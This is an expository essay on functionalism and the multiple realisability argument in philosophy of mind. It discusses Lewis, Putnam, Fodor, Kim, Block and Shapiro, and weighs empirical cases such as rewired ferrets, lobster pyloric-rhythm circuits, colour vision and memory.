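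Lewis and Armstrong used "pain" for the realiser, and concluded that pain is a brain state. Hilary Putnam, who compared mental states with the states of a computing machine, used it for the role state, as did Jerry Fodor, and both concluded that pain is not a brain state. *Kim's Functionalism* points out that philosophers who take the second view are also identity theorists of a sort, because they identify pain with a functional state. Feigl and Smart identified it with a brain state, which functionalists regard as only one of its possible realisers.

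Block argues that the two sides agree about more than they seem to. Lewis accepted that *having* pain is having some state or other with the right causal role. When he said pain is a brain state, it was like saying the winning number is 37. That may be true, but being 37 isn't what all winning numbers have in common.

Kim identified each instance of a role-defined property with an instance of its realiser. If a woman is thirsty because she is in brain state B, then on this occasion her being thirsty is her being in B. Kim defended this identification against the objection that having some state or other that plays the role isn't the same as having B in particular. He argued that the two instances have exactly the same causal powers, so nobody could detect a difference between them. The identification protects thirst from his own exclusion argument, because her thirst moves her arm if B does.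 He was more doubtful about thirst as a general property, and suggested that we might have only a general concept, which picks out different physical properties in different creatures.

A functionalist can explain why thirst accompanies brain state B whether "thirst" refers to the realiser or to the role state. If it refers to the realiser, they occur together because they are the same thing. If it refers to the role state, being in B is one way of being thirsty, as being scarlet is one way of being red. Non-reductive physicalists wanted this kind of guarantee, but B guarantees thirst only under laws of nature that give B the right causes and effects.

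### The madman and the Martian

In his 1980 essay "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", Lewis imagined a man whose pain has unusual causes and effects. It comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach, turns his mind to mathematics, and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who reacts to injury as we do but has nothing like our neurons. He wanted to allow that both could be in pain. If pain is a human brain state, the Martian has none, and if it is any state that plays pain's usual causal role in the individual concerned, the madman has none.

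Lewis answered that someone is in pain if he is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. A state plays that role in a population if it has the right causes and effects in nearly all the members who are in that state. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role in other people, and the Martian is in pain because he is in the state that plays it in Martians.

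Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, lists Lewis's criteria for an appropriate population. It might be us, since "pain" is our word. It should include the individual, who shouldn't be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind such as a species. The madman is exceptional among humans and the Martian isn't one of us, but Lewis thought meeting the other criteria was enough in each case.

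None of these conditions concerns what happens inside the individual. Schwitzgebel imagines a man in a state that plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and a few others. On Lewis's account, the man is in pain. But if he killed everyone except those few, he would no longer be exceptional, and his pain would turn into hunger without any change in his body.

One reader of Schwitzgebel's post replied that the dead still count toward what is typical. If a company builds a prototype car without seat belts and goes bankrupt before making another, the prototype is still an unusual example of its model. Lewis could probably give the same reply. According to Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen*, Lewis counted past and future people, and even people in similar possible worlds, so a massacre wouldn't change what is typical.

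This reply doesn't solve the deeper problem that two creatures could be exactly alike inside while one was in pain and the other was hungry, because they belonged to different species. It is plausible that thinking of Vienna depends on things outside a person's body, but much less plausible that pain does. Schwitzgebel concludes that materialists must accept one of three bizarre results: the madman feels no pain, the Martian feels none, or someone's pain can depend on what happens in other bodies or in the distant past.

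Dropping the claim that the madman is in pain may be the least damaging of these options. We readily believe he is in pain mainly because we imagine his state feeling the way pain feels to us. A functionalist who relies on this intuition is therefore relying on how pain feels, which is the aspect of pain hardest to define by its causal role.

### Elliott's six mice

Elliott thinks functionalism is one of the best approaches to the mind, but that Lewis's allowance for a few exceptions is far too permissive. He imagines six mice that can be in only two mental states, M_a and M_b, which typically cause a-like and b-like behaviour. Each mouse has five neurons of two types.

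| Mouse | Type-a neurons | Type-b neurons | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | a-like |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | a-like |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | a-like |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | b-like |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | b-like |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | b-like |

If "few exceptions" means no more than one, we can group the mice in at least two ways. The obvious way is to take M_a as the state of having mostly type-a neurons, so that mice 1, 2 and 3 are in M_a and the others are in M_b. But we could also count the brains of mice 1, 2 and 6 as being in one physical state and those of mice 3, 4 and 5 as being in another. The first state still goes with a-like behaviour, except in mouse 6, and the second with b-like behaviour, except in mouse 3.

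Mouse 3 is a normal mouse in M_a on the obvious grouping, but a mad mouse in M_b on the alternative. We can swap other pairs in the same way, so Lewis's definition doesn't settle which state any of the mice is in. In a population of billions, moving one person between groups changes what is typical even less. Elliott concludes that Lewis's formulation of the theory would let us attribute almost any consistent set of beliefs, desires and feelings to anybody.

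One repair is to prefer the grouping with the fewest exceptions. This gives the right answer for the mice, but it also implies that the madman is never in pain, because leaving him out would always reduce the exceptions. Another is to prefer the most natural grouping, since having mostly type-a neurons seems a more genuine physical state than being mouse 1, 2 or 6. But this requires an account of what makes a state natural. It also requires human brains to be sufficiently alike, which is uncertain because brains can reorganise after injury. Thirst is a relatively promising case for this repair, because the cells in the subfornical organ share a location and a genetic marker.

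### Where definitions by role run out

Few words have strict defining conditions. Even "liquid" has borderline cases, such as pitch, which shatters under a hammer but flows over the years. Similarly, a castaway may be desperately thirsty but refuse to drink seawater, and a guest may drink water out of politeness without being thirsty. Lewis allowed for such cases by speaking of typical causes and effects, and by requiring only that most of the platitudes be true. This leaves some cases in which nothing settles whether a creature is thirsty. A functionalist can accept that, since he can still explain the pairing in the clear cases. But he does need our mental words to get their meanings from the platitudes, which Lewis called a working hypothesis that he had not tested.

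Beliefs raise a different problem, because they can be mistaken. If the thirsty woman takes a glass of vodka for water, her belief is wrong, and she ought to have believed something else. A belief's causal role consists of its usual causes and effects, and it isn't obvious how these could make the belief wrong. Saul Kripke raised a similar difficulty about arithmetic. People are disposed to make errors when they add, so we can't simply infer what someone means by "plus" from the answers they would give.

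A functionalist might appeal to what a state is for. A heart that stops pumping is failing to do what hearts are for, and Elliott suggests that to play a role, a state might need to have the function of playing it, rather than just play it with few exceptions. But if a state gets its function from evolutionary history, two physically identical creatures with different ancestors could differ mentally. This may be acceptable for beliefs, which often depend on a creature's surroundings and past. According to Sabatés (2005), in *Kim, Jaegwon*, Kim thought that beliefs and every other kind of mental state could be defined functionally, except the qualities of experience.

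Kim made this exception because he took the way an experience feels to be intrinsic, meaning that the experience has it in itself and not through its relations to other things. Defining the feeling by its causes and effects would therefore eliminate it. Kim also noted that we can imagine designing a machine that perceives, reasons and uses information to guide its behaviour, but that we have no idea how to begin designing one that has experiences, except by copying something we already know to be conscious. If we could define the feeling of thirst by a role, we could start from the role and look for a mechanism to play it. Kim thought we couldn't define it this way, so he expected that brute laws might be all we could find to connect feelings with the brain.

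Lewis (1983) disagreed, arguing in *Philosophical Papers* that pain is a feeling, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how that state feels. He accepted that someone who has never tasted Vegemite can't learn from physiology lessons what it tastes like. But in his view she lacks only some abilities, such as recognising or imagining the taste, and there is no further fact for her to learn.

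Lewis and Kim agree that a correct definition of a mental state by its causal role would leave nothing unexplained about its pairing with a brain state. They disagree about whether a feeling can be defined this way, and Lewis's reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that it can. Block thinks it is clearly conceivable that something could have the whole causal role of pain without being pain. If that is also possible, Lewis has explained why certain brain states make us wince and complain, but not why they hurt.

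## The argument that one capacity can have many material bases

If we define thirst by its causal role, we leave open what plays that role, and different materials might play it in different animals. In 1967 Hilary Putnam used this sort of variety to argue against the identity theory, in a paper he later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). With this argument he persuaded a large majority of philosophers of mind to give up type identity.

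### The octopus

An identity theorist who thinks that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain has to find a state that every creature in pain shares. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses have very different brains, but all of them would have to be capable of this state, and so would any extraterrestrial that feels pain. No creature that can't feel pain could be capable of it. Putnam took identity theorists to be making the same claim about every psychological state, so he needed only one exception. His example was hunger:

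1. If every psychological state is a physical-chemical state of the brain, then creatures in the same psychological state are in the same physical-chemical state.
2. A mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while their brains are in different physical-chemical states.
3. So at least one psychological state is not a physical-chemical state of the brain.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger or some other state would fit the second premise. He didn't claim to be certain, because evolution might have arrived at a single physical basis for pain everywhere, though he called this an ambitious hypothesis. Octopus and mammal eyes, for example, evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, but have almost the same structure.

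Place and Smart claimed only that sensations are brain processes, so hunger is not the best example to use against them. Place didn't think that desires were brain processes, so he could have accepted that the desire for food has a different basis in an octopus. Putnam needs a case like pain to argue against Place, but Putnam was more cautious about pain than about hunger.

### A machine with two states

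Putnam argued against the identity theory by claiming that another hypothesis is more likely, namely that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He explained this hypothesis by comparing organisms with abstract computing machines. A machine table lists a machine's possible states and gives its output and next state for each combination of state and input. Here is a table for an imaginary animal with only two states.

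| State | Input: the blood becomes concentrated | Input: water comes into view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for water; go to state 2 | Ignore it; stay in state 1 |
| 2 | Keep looking; stay in state 2 | Drink; go to state 1 |

State 2 is a very crude version of thirst, because an animal in state 2 drinks water that it would walk past in state 1. The table identifies state 2 only by its relations to the inputs, the outputs and state 1, so state 2 might be a pattern of nerve activity in one animal and a build-up of some chemical in another. Both animals realise the table as long as each has two states with these relations. Machine functionalism is the view that psychological states are defined by a table of this kind.

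Putnam's own machines were more complicated. They move between states with certain probabilities, so an animal in state 2 that sees water might drink nine times in ten and otherwise keep looking. To feel pain, an organism must also have something like preferences, learn from experience, and have sensors that signal damage. It is in pain when those sensors send it certain inputs, which it strongly prefers to avoid. (Putnam added that no part of the organism may meet these conditions separately, so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as a single sufferer.)

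His main evidence was how we decide that an animal is thirsty. We wouldn't call it thirsty unless it seemed to be trying to drink and stopped once it had drunk enough. So any animals we call thirsty will at least seem to have a roughly similar organisation, but we have much less reason to expect their brain chemistry to match.

In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) agreed with Putnam in rejecting the identity theory, but thought that the states in a machine table were also poor candidates for psychological states. A machine is in only one such state at a time, whereas a person can be thirsty and have toothache at once. A table has a finite list of states, but there is no limit to the sums that someone could in principle believe (1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4 and so on).

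Tables also distinguish states too finely. If one man is most likely to say "damn" when he stubs his toe and another is most likely to say "darn", the two men are in different states, so they have different types of pain. Any state that leads to one of these states also differs from any state that leads to the other. A single difference can therefore leave two tables with no states in common.

By that standard, an octopus and a human would almost certainly not share hunger, which was Putnam's objection to the identity theory. Functionalists can avoid this problem by defining psychological states more loosely, as Lewis did when he required only that most of the platitudes be true. Block and Fodor thought this broader functionalism could survive most of their objections, but were less sure it could account for how pain feels.

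### Possible realisers and actual ones

Multiple realisability is the possibility that one psychological state has different physical realisers, and multiple realisation is its actual occurrence. The possibility alone is enough to refute the identity theory only if identities are necessary.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes two people, Alexander and Madeleine. When Alexander is in pain, his C-fibres fire, but when Madeleine is in pain, a different kind of fibre fires. If identities are necessary, as philosophers who follow Kripke hold, the mere possibility of someone like Madeleine refutes the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres. These philosophers can therefore use imaginary beings, such as Martians, as counterexamples.

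Being able to imagine Madeleine doesn't show that she is possible. We can imagine water that isn't H₂O, but if water is H₂O, such water is impossible. An identity theorist can say the same about pain without C-fibres. Some philosophers add that we don't yet know enough about pain to tell whether we are imagining a real possibility.

Place and Smart offered the identity as an empirical hypothesis, so a real octopus may be evidence against it, but an imaginary Martian is not. Putnam also counted creatures that don't exist, if the laws of nature allow them, and actual animals are our best guide to what those laws allow. Block and Fodor appealed to recovery from brain injury, similar behaviour in distantly related species, and the prospect of building machines with minds, though how well such evidence supports multiple realisation is a separate question.

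### Money and the laws of physics

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument from psychology to other sciences. One of his examples was Gresham's law in economics, usually stated as "bad money drives out good". The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signed cheques. Fodor accepted that every exchange is a physical event. But he thought that what these events have in common isn't physical, so a physical description that covered them all would be a long disjunction (a list of alternatives joined by "or").

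The same is true of thirst if it has many realisers. To reduce a law about thirst to physics in the traditional way, we would need a bridge law that links thirst with a single physical kind. Instead we would have something like this:

x is thirsty ↔ (P₁x or P₂x or … or Pₙx)

The arrow means "if and only if". P₁ might be a state of mammals' brains, P₂ a state of octopuses' brains, and so on. The list is open-ended because a law would have to cover every possible thirsty creature, not just those that exist.

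Fodor argued that such a disjunction isn't a physical kind. Kinds are what laws are about, and we can't always make a new law by joining two others with "or". It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat. It is also true that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat, but this doesn't seem to be a further law.

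Economists could avoid the disjunction by treating wampum, banknotes and cheques as separate kinds, each with its own laws. But then they could not state Gresham's law, or anything else about money in general. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology need their own kinds, which cut across the kinds of physics. He still thought that every psychological event might be a physical event, and that scientists could explain, one mechanism at a time, how such events come to follow psychological laws. He considered this kind of explanation the main point of reduction.

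### Lottery numbers and temperature

In a 1969 review, David Lewis replied to Putnam by comparing pain with the winning number in a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains the comparison. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 seem inconsistent, but they can all be true if there is one winning number per week, and 03 won this week and 61 last week. Similarly, pain might be the firing of C-fibres in humans and something else in octopuses. An identity theorist only has to specify which kind of creature he means.

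Physicists already accept restricted identities like these for temperature, which is a textbook case of reduction even though its basis varies. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where molecules can only vibrate within a lattice, it is the average of their maximum kinetic energies. It is different again in a plasma, where the molecules have broken apart, and even a vacuum can have a temperature.

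Temperature has countless realisers even within a single gas. If three molecules have energies of 1, 2 and 3 units, the average is 2, and it is also 2 if their energies are 0, 1 and 5. The philosopher John Bickle uses this to argue that a property may be reducible even if its realiser in a single object keeps changing.

The gas isn't a very good parallel for money or hunger. The different sets of energies share a physical quantity, their average, but it isn't clear that hungry octopuses and hungry humans share anything comparable. A closer parallel is the difference between temperature in a gas and temperature in a vacuum. Physicists can say why both count as temperature, since each determines which way heat will flow. An identity theorist who follows this model must likewise say what makes the human state and the octopus state both pain. Ned Block raised this objection to restricted identities,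 asking what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them pains.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, wrote that pains have the same pattern of causes and effects. He pointed out that functionalists can't offer more than this, since they don't think pains have anything else in common.

### Jade and local reductions

Kim didn't dispute that pain has many realisers, but he thought Fodor had drawn the wrong conclusion. Kim argued that if the realisers are as diverse as Fodor supposed, there can't be a single science of pain.

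Kim's example was jade, a name for two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all to be green, but every piece turns out to have been jadeite. The samples are strong evidence that jadeite is green, but not that nephrite is. If "jade is green" were a law, each green sample would give us some reason to expect the next piece of jade to be green, whichever mineral it was. Kim concluded that there are two laws here, one for each mineral, rather than one law about jade.

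Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the same reasoning with a drug. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them is also a person with arthritis or lupus. If their cases were good evidence that the drug helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, we would have evidence that it helps people with lupus without having tried it on anyone who has lupus.

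Kim did not object to a category merely because it can be described using "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, but we can still learn about the others by studying African emeralds, because emeralds are alike in the relevant ways wherever they come from.

Kim thought that pain might be like jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, they do so because of how the human brain works, so we have no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work quite differently. On Kim's view, each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realiser, so pains with very different realisers don't belong to a single scientific kind. He also argued that Fodor can't accept pain in scientific laws while excluding the disjunction of its realisers, since a creature is in pain if and only if it has one of those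 realisers.

Fodor later objected that the minerals that count as jade form a closed list of two, whereas the list of pain's possible realisers is open. Block replied that this strengthens Kim's argument, because we have even less reason to extend a law to realisers on an open list.

In place of a general psychology, Kim proposed separate psychologies for humans, reptiles and so on. Scientists could reduce each of them to the biology of the creatures it covers, which he called a local reduction. The bridge law for human pain, where N is a neural state, would have this form:

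If x is human, then (x is in pain ↔ x is in N).

The realiser might also vary from one human to another, or over one person's life. Kim replied that we could then restrict the law further. This might make research less worthwhile, he said, but it wouldn't affect the principle. Ronald Endicott objected that if we restrict the kinds too far, we are no longer reducing types, only identifying tokens. Fodor already accepted token identity, so a restriction to one person at one moment would leave little for him and Kim to disagree about.

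### What separate psychologies would miss

Block argued in 1978 that if we make psychological kinds narrow enough to match neural kinds, psychologists lose most of their generalisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn that shows what they would lose. A man in the United States sees a car crash, takes out his phone and presses 9 and then 1. He will almost certainly press 1 again, because he wants help and knows the emergency number. People can learn that number, notice an emergency and press the keys in many different ways, which may have little in common physiologically. A separate explanation for each combination would miss the generalisation that covers them all.

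In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) gives less weight to breadth. Scientists want depth as well as generality, and he thinks no objective rule makes a broad explanation better than a detailed one. This is a good reason not to dismiss local reductions, but it doesn't restore the broad generalisations.

Kim asked why we should expect a generalisation to hold for creatures with different realisers. Block answers that the laws of nature limit what a thinking thing can be made of and how it can work, which is why teacups can think and talk in Walt Disney's films but not in reality. Evolution also tends to produce similar solutions to similar problems. So the realisers of a psychological state may differ a great deal and still have enough in common to support some laws.

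He gives an example from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Someone who enjoys an unfamiliar fruit will probably pick a similar one from the bowl next time. Shepard found that the probability of treating a new thing like a familiar one falls exponentially as the two seem less alike to the perceiver. This holds for pigeons judging colours and for people judging Morse code, and Shepard showed that a good engineer would build this pattern into a creature. We can therefore expect it in other evolved creatures.

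Other facts about the mind are probably accidents of how human bodies work. During the Second World War, some pilots in unpressurised planes felt pain that turned out to come from earlier dental work done without a local anaesthetic. We have little reason to expect this in a creature with a very different nervous system. Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which properties we want to generalise about.

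This seems a better description of psychology than either Fodor's or Kim's, but it also slightly weakens Putnam's argument. The more the laws of nature limit the ways of making a creature that feels pain, the more likely all such creatures are to share some physical feature. Block expects them to be more alike in general design than in materials, but he admits that nobody knows how strict the limits are.

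### Two arrangements that both bring thirst

The example with four arrangements and three capacities contains a case of multiple realisation. In assignment A, creatures with arrangement 1 and creatures with arrangement 2 all feel thirst. So thirst can't be identical with either arrangement, because some creatures feel thirst without arrangement 1 and others feel it without arrangement 2. An identity theorist can still say, as Lewis would, that thirst is arrangement 1 in some creatures and arrangement 2 in others.

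In assignment B, arrangements 3 and 4 bring thirst, arrangement 1 brings hunger, and arrangement 2 brings an itch. Putnam's argument rules out a general identity between thirst and any one arrangement in both A and B, so it can't explain why the actual assignment is A and not B. Restricted identities, like bridge laws, don't explain this either, since every assignment has its own set of them.

Putnam thought that once we identify pain with a functional state, we needn't ask why the two go together, much as identity theorists thought about brain states. But if thirst is partly a matter of how it feels, multiple realisation means we must also explain why arrangement 2 feels the same as arrangement 1, when the two may be physically quite different. If we found a single realiser, we would no longer have to explain that, but we would still have to explain why it feels like thirst. Kim noted that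 philosophers who take hurting to be what all pains have in common would regard pain's connection with the brain as brute even if pain went with the same brain state in every species.

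## Whether nature does realise one capacity in different ways

Putnam thought hunger probably has different physical bases in mammals and octopuses, because their brains are so different. But brains can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with hunger, and an octopus's hunger may not be quite the same state as ours. To find an actual case of multiple realisation, we need creatures that share a capacity but whose physical bases for it differ in ways relevant to that capacity.

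### Corkscrews and watches

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realisations of a corkscrew, because colour has no effect on how they pull corks. He thought the same about a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, because the metals do not differ in the properties that make them suitable for removing corks. A corkscrew that levers the cork out and a device that pumps air underneath it would be a better candidate for multiple realisation, since they work on different principles.

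Shapiro then posed a dilemma. If two realisers share most of the properties that enable them to do the job, they aren't really different. If they share few of these properties, few laws will hold for both, and those will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. We would then have little reason to treat them as one scientific kind. The dilemma seems to leave out cases in between. Shepard's law, for example, covers both pigeons and people and isn't dull.

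Thomas Polger and Shapiro later worked out four conditions for multiple realisation, which they summarise in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). Their example is a digital watch and an analogue watch:

1. One system of classification puts them together. (Both are watches and not toasters.)
2. Another system separates them. (A jeweller would repair them differently.)
3. The features that separate them are among those that make them both watches. (Each keeps time by its own kind of mechanism.)
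4. They differ by more than the ordinary variation within a kind. (Two analogue watches with minute hands of different lengths would fail this condition.)

An hourglass isn't enough like a watch to meet the first condition. Polger and Shapiro sum up the conditions by saying that realisers must be "differently the same", meaning that their differences must help produce what they have in common. They accept that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects pass this test.

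Other philosophers think this is too strict. *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (Aizawa 2022) defends an account that Aizawa developed with Carl Gillett, on which the steel and aluminium corkscrews do have different realisers. The atoms of the two metals have different properties, and each set of properties enables the corkscrew to remove corks. The difference must be relevant to removing corks, so a trace element that only tinted the metal yellow wouldn't count. But Aizawa and Gillett always specify the level at which realisers differ. Corkscrews with different realisers at the level of atoms may have the same realisers at the level of levers and screws. Similarly, if thirst has different realisers at the level of molecules, it may still have only one at the level of brain circuits.

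### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Surgeons can cut off the signals from a newborn ferret's ears to its auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes then grow into the auditory thalamus instead, and the auditory cortex receives signals from the eyes as it develops. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported that ferrets could see with this rewired cortex.

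Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how the experimenters ruled out the possibility that rewired ferrets would experience a flash of light as a sound. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain, and trained the ferrets to go one way when they heard a sound and the other way when they saw a light with the normal side. When the experimenters then presented a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned to go for lights.

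*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a further test of whether the auditory cortex was responsible for a rewired ferret's ability to detect lights. Damaging the ordinary visual relay had little effect on this ability. But when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferret became much worse at detecting lights, though not sounds.

The rewired ferrets could distinguish coarse stripes from finer ones, but they couldn't make out stripes as fine as those a normal visual pathway can resolve. According to the Pallas Lab, later experiments found that the rewiring also impaired the auditory functions that remained in the rewired cortex.

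Shapiro doubts that this is a case of multiple realisation, partly because the ferrets saw less well than normal ferrets and so may not have had quite the same capacity. This reason isn't convincing by itself, because a short-sighted person can still see. If sharing the capacity required seeing exactly equally well, hardly any two people would share it.

His other reason is that the auditory cortex had come to resemble visual cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) compared the two in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*. In normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to lines at a particular angle, and cells that prefer the same angle lie close together. The rewired auditory cortex had developed such cells, and they were just as selective, but its map of angles was less orderly. It had about 1.1 "pinwheels" (points around which the preferred angles are arranged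 in a circle) per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. Its long-range connections were more evenly spaced than those of normal auditory cortex, but less so than those of visual cortex.

Shapiro concludes that the remaining differences between the ferrets' brains explain only the differences in how they see. If so, the case fails the fourth condition. However, the cells were equally selective in both kinds of cortex, even though the maps differed. Sharma and colleagues infer that selective cells don't depend on an orderly map. If they are right, the map's layout is as irrelevant to the cells' selectivity as colour is to a corkscrew, which supports Shapiro for a different reason.

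Makin and Krakauer doubt that the auditory cortex acquired a new way of processing signals. Von Melchner and her colleagues had themselves suggested that the main sensory areas all perform similar operations on whatever signals they receive. In that case, the rewired ferrets have the usual realiser of sight in an unusual place. An identity theorist can accept this only if he identifies seeing with a kind of process rather than with activity in a particular part of the brain.

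### Recovery from brain damage

Block and Fodor also appealed to the brain's ability to recover from injury. If another part of the brain takes over a lost capacity, the capacity seems to have had two realisers. One difficulty is that the function sometimes changes too. When a monkey loses the nerve supply from part of its hand, the brain cells that responded to that part may begin to respond to another. Polger and Shapiro point out that these cells are now doing something different, so this isn't a case of one function with two realisers.

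In *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, Maimon and Hemmo (2022) use several case studies to argue that the brain's plasticity, or capacity to change, comes from mechanisms that were already there. They conclude that plasticity is not evidence of multiple realisation, and that this strengthens the identity theory.

Most people rely mainly on the left side of the brain for language, but some children who have a stroke on that side around the time of birth develop normal language using the right side. Makin and Krakauer point out that the same areas on the right are already active, though less strongly, when people with undamaged brains process language. So the children may be making more use of a mechanism that everyone has.

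But there can be more than one realiser even if a mechanism already existed. A house with a gas boiler and an electric heater has two ways of heating water even before one of them breaks. It also matters whether the two sides of the brain process language in the same way. Their methods are probably similar, since the areas on the right are the counterparts of those on the left. But in adults the connections of the two sides differ measurably, and adults recover language much less well after a stroke on the left.

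The cases in *Multiple Realizability, Identity Theory, and the Gradual Reorganization Principle* are harder to explain away. They involve people who have no measurable psychological deficit despite vast brain damage that came on gradually. A critic can't say that these people have lost part of the capacity unless the tests missed something, but could still say that the surviving tissue works in the same way as the tissue it replaced.

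Carrie Figdor finds evidence in people without brain damage too. Brain scans often show activity in different areas when different people do the same task, or when one person repeats it. Figdor argues that some but not all of these cases are multiple realisation, and concludes that the hypothesis is still viable.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster's rhythm

A small group of nerve cells in the lobster's digestive system produces a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm. In each cycle, three types of cell fire in turn, each in a short burst. In recordings from 99 lobsters, a cycle lasted about a second and a half on average.

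In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a simplified circuit with three cells and seven synapses, the connections through which one cell affects another. They used five versions of two of the cells and six of the third. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six. The weakest setting was no connection at all, and the strongest was enough to dominate the receiving cell. They ran every combination, which made

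5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

About 4 million of these, or 20 per cent, produced the three bursts in the right order. The researchers then checked 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst lasted, against the ranges they had measured in real lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest setting. The other was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. The researchers also grouped circuits whose rhythms were within 10 per cent of a chosen example on every feature. Even within these groups, most of the synapses varied over the whole range. Different settings can produce the same rhythm because a change in one setting can make up for a change in another.

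The circuits seem to do better than the ferrets on Polger and Shapiro's last two conditions. Synapse strengths help produce the rhythm, and they can differ greatly while the rhythm stays almost the same. It is less clear that the circuits meet the second condition, because a neuroscientist might not classify them as different kinds of circuit. They all have the same three cell types, and she could regard them as one circuit with different settings. *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity* defends the identity theory in this way, by distinguishing variation within a type of realiser from variation between types.

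The case is less tidy than temperature in a gas, because no simple quantity like an average seems to distinguish the successful circuits. Some of them also lack connections that others have, so they differ in arrangement as well as in the strength of their parts.

A later study in the journal *eLife*, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested how such circuits respond to change. (Conductance is how easily current flows.) The researchers produced 100 models with similar rhythms but widely different settings. Each had 27 settings within its cells and seven for its synapses. They changed these settings at random by up to 100 per cent and recorded how often the rhythm survived. Some models kept their rhythm through changes that disrupted others, but all were more sensitive to changes within the cells than to changes in the synapses.

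So two circuits can produce the same rhythm now but differ in what would stop them. They share a capacity if we define it as the capacity to produce this rhythm in normal conditions, but not if we include everything each circuit would do in other conditions. The sensitivity to changes within cells may show that different realisers can share an informative law, which Shapiro's dilemma seemed to exclude, or it may be a sign that the circuits belong to one kind after all.

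The models are much simpler than a real lobster's circuit, but experimenters have found that conductances in the same identified cell differ severalfold from one animal to another. The larger limitation is that a digestive rhythm isn't a psychological capacity, so the results are relevant to thirst or memory only if the circuits responsible for those are similarly flexible.

### Colour vision

Aizawa thinks human colour vision is a psychological example of the same sort. Men with normal colour vision may have either of two versions of an eye pigment. The two versions differ in a single amino acid and absorb slightly different wavelengths of light, but men with either version can pass the Ishihara test, which involves reading numerals on coloured plates.

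A more sensitive test can tell the two groups apart, because they match colours slightly differently. Polger and Shapiro therefore regard the pigments as a source of individual differences in colour vision rather than as two realisers of the same capacity. In *Empirical Evidence for Intraspecific Multiple Realization?* (2020), Strappini, Martelli and colleagues agree that even slight differences in colour perception would rule out multiple realisation here, though they are more sympathetic to Aizawa's general approach.

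Aizawa answers by pointing to transducin, a protein that passes on the signal after the pigment has absorbed light. The pigments have already responded differently to different colours by this stage, so he argues that people could have different versions of transducin and still distinguish exactly the same colours. Geneticists know of mutations in transducin, and Aizawa thinks some of them probably change its relevant properties.

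If he is right, the case meets the fourth condition, because the realisers differ while the capacity stays the same. But the two versions of transducin perform the same step in the same process, much as steel and aluminium both make a corkscrew rigid. Someone who thinks the corkscrews have only one realiser will probably think the same about colour vision.

### Memory in mammals and bees

Bees differ from people much more than two people with different pigments differ from each other. Polger's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as an example of apparent multiple realisation. Human memory depends on the hippocampus, while bees remember using their mushroom bodies, which are a very different kind of structure.

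John Bickle argues that the difference disappears at the level of molecules. To form a lasting memory, an animal has to convert a short-term memory, which is easily disrupted, into a stable one. Experiments have found that the same chain of chemical signals inside nerve cells is involved in this conversion in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. Animals bred with an altered version of one protein in this chain can form short-term memories but not long-term ones. Bickle expects to find more shared mechanisms of this kind, because evolution rarely changes the parts of a protein that a cell depends on.

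Aizawa replies that the proteins differ between these species. Their amino acid sequences are different, so they probably also differ in properties that matter, such as how strongly they bind to other molecules. He concedes that this is only probable, since the experiments he cites didn't measure those properties directly.

A more serious problem for Bickle is that evolution preserves such molecules partly because many kinds of tissue use them, and most of those tissues don't remember anything. The chemical signals therefore can't be sufficient for memory. They contribute to it only in a suitable circuit, and bees and mammals seem to differ most in their circuits.

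It is also uncertain whether bees and people have the same capacity. A bee can learn where to find food, but a person can also recall a particular afternoon from childhood. If "memory" covers everything an animal retains from experience, bees and people both have it, but the category may be too broad to be much use to psychologists. If it means something narrower, such as learning to link a smell with food, we would need to compare the parts of each brain that do that, and in people these may not include the hippocampus.

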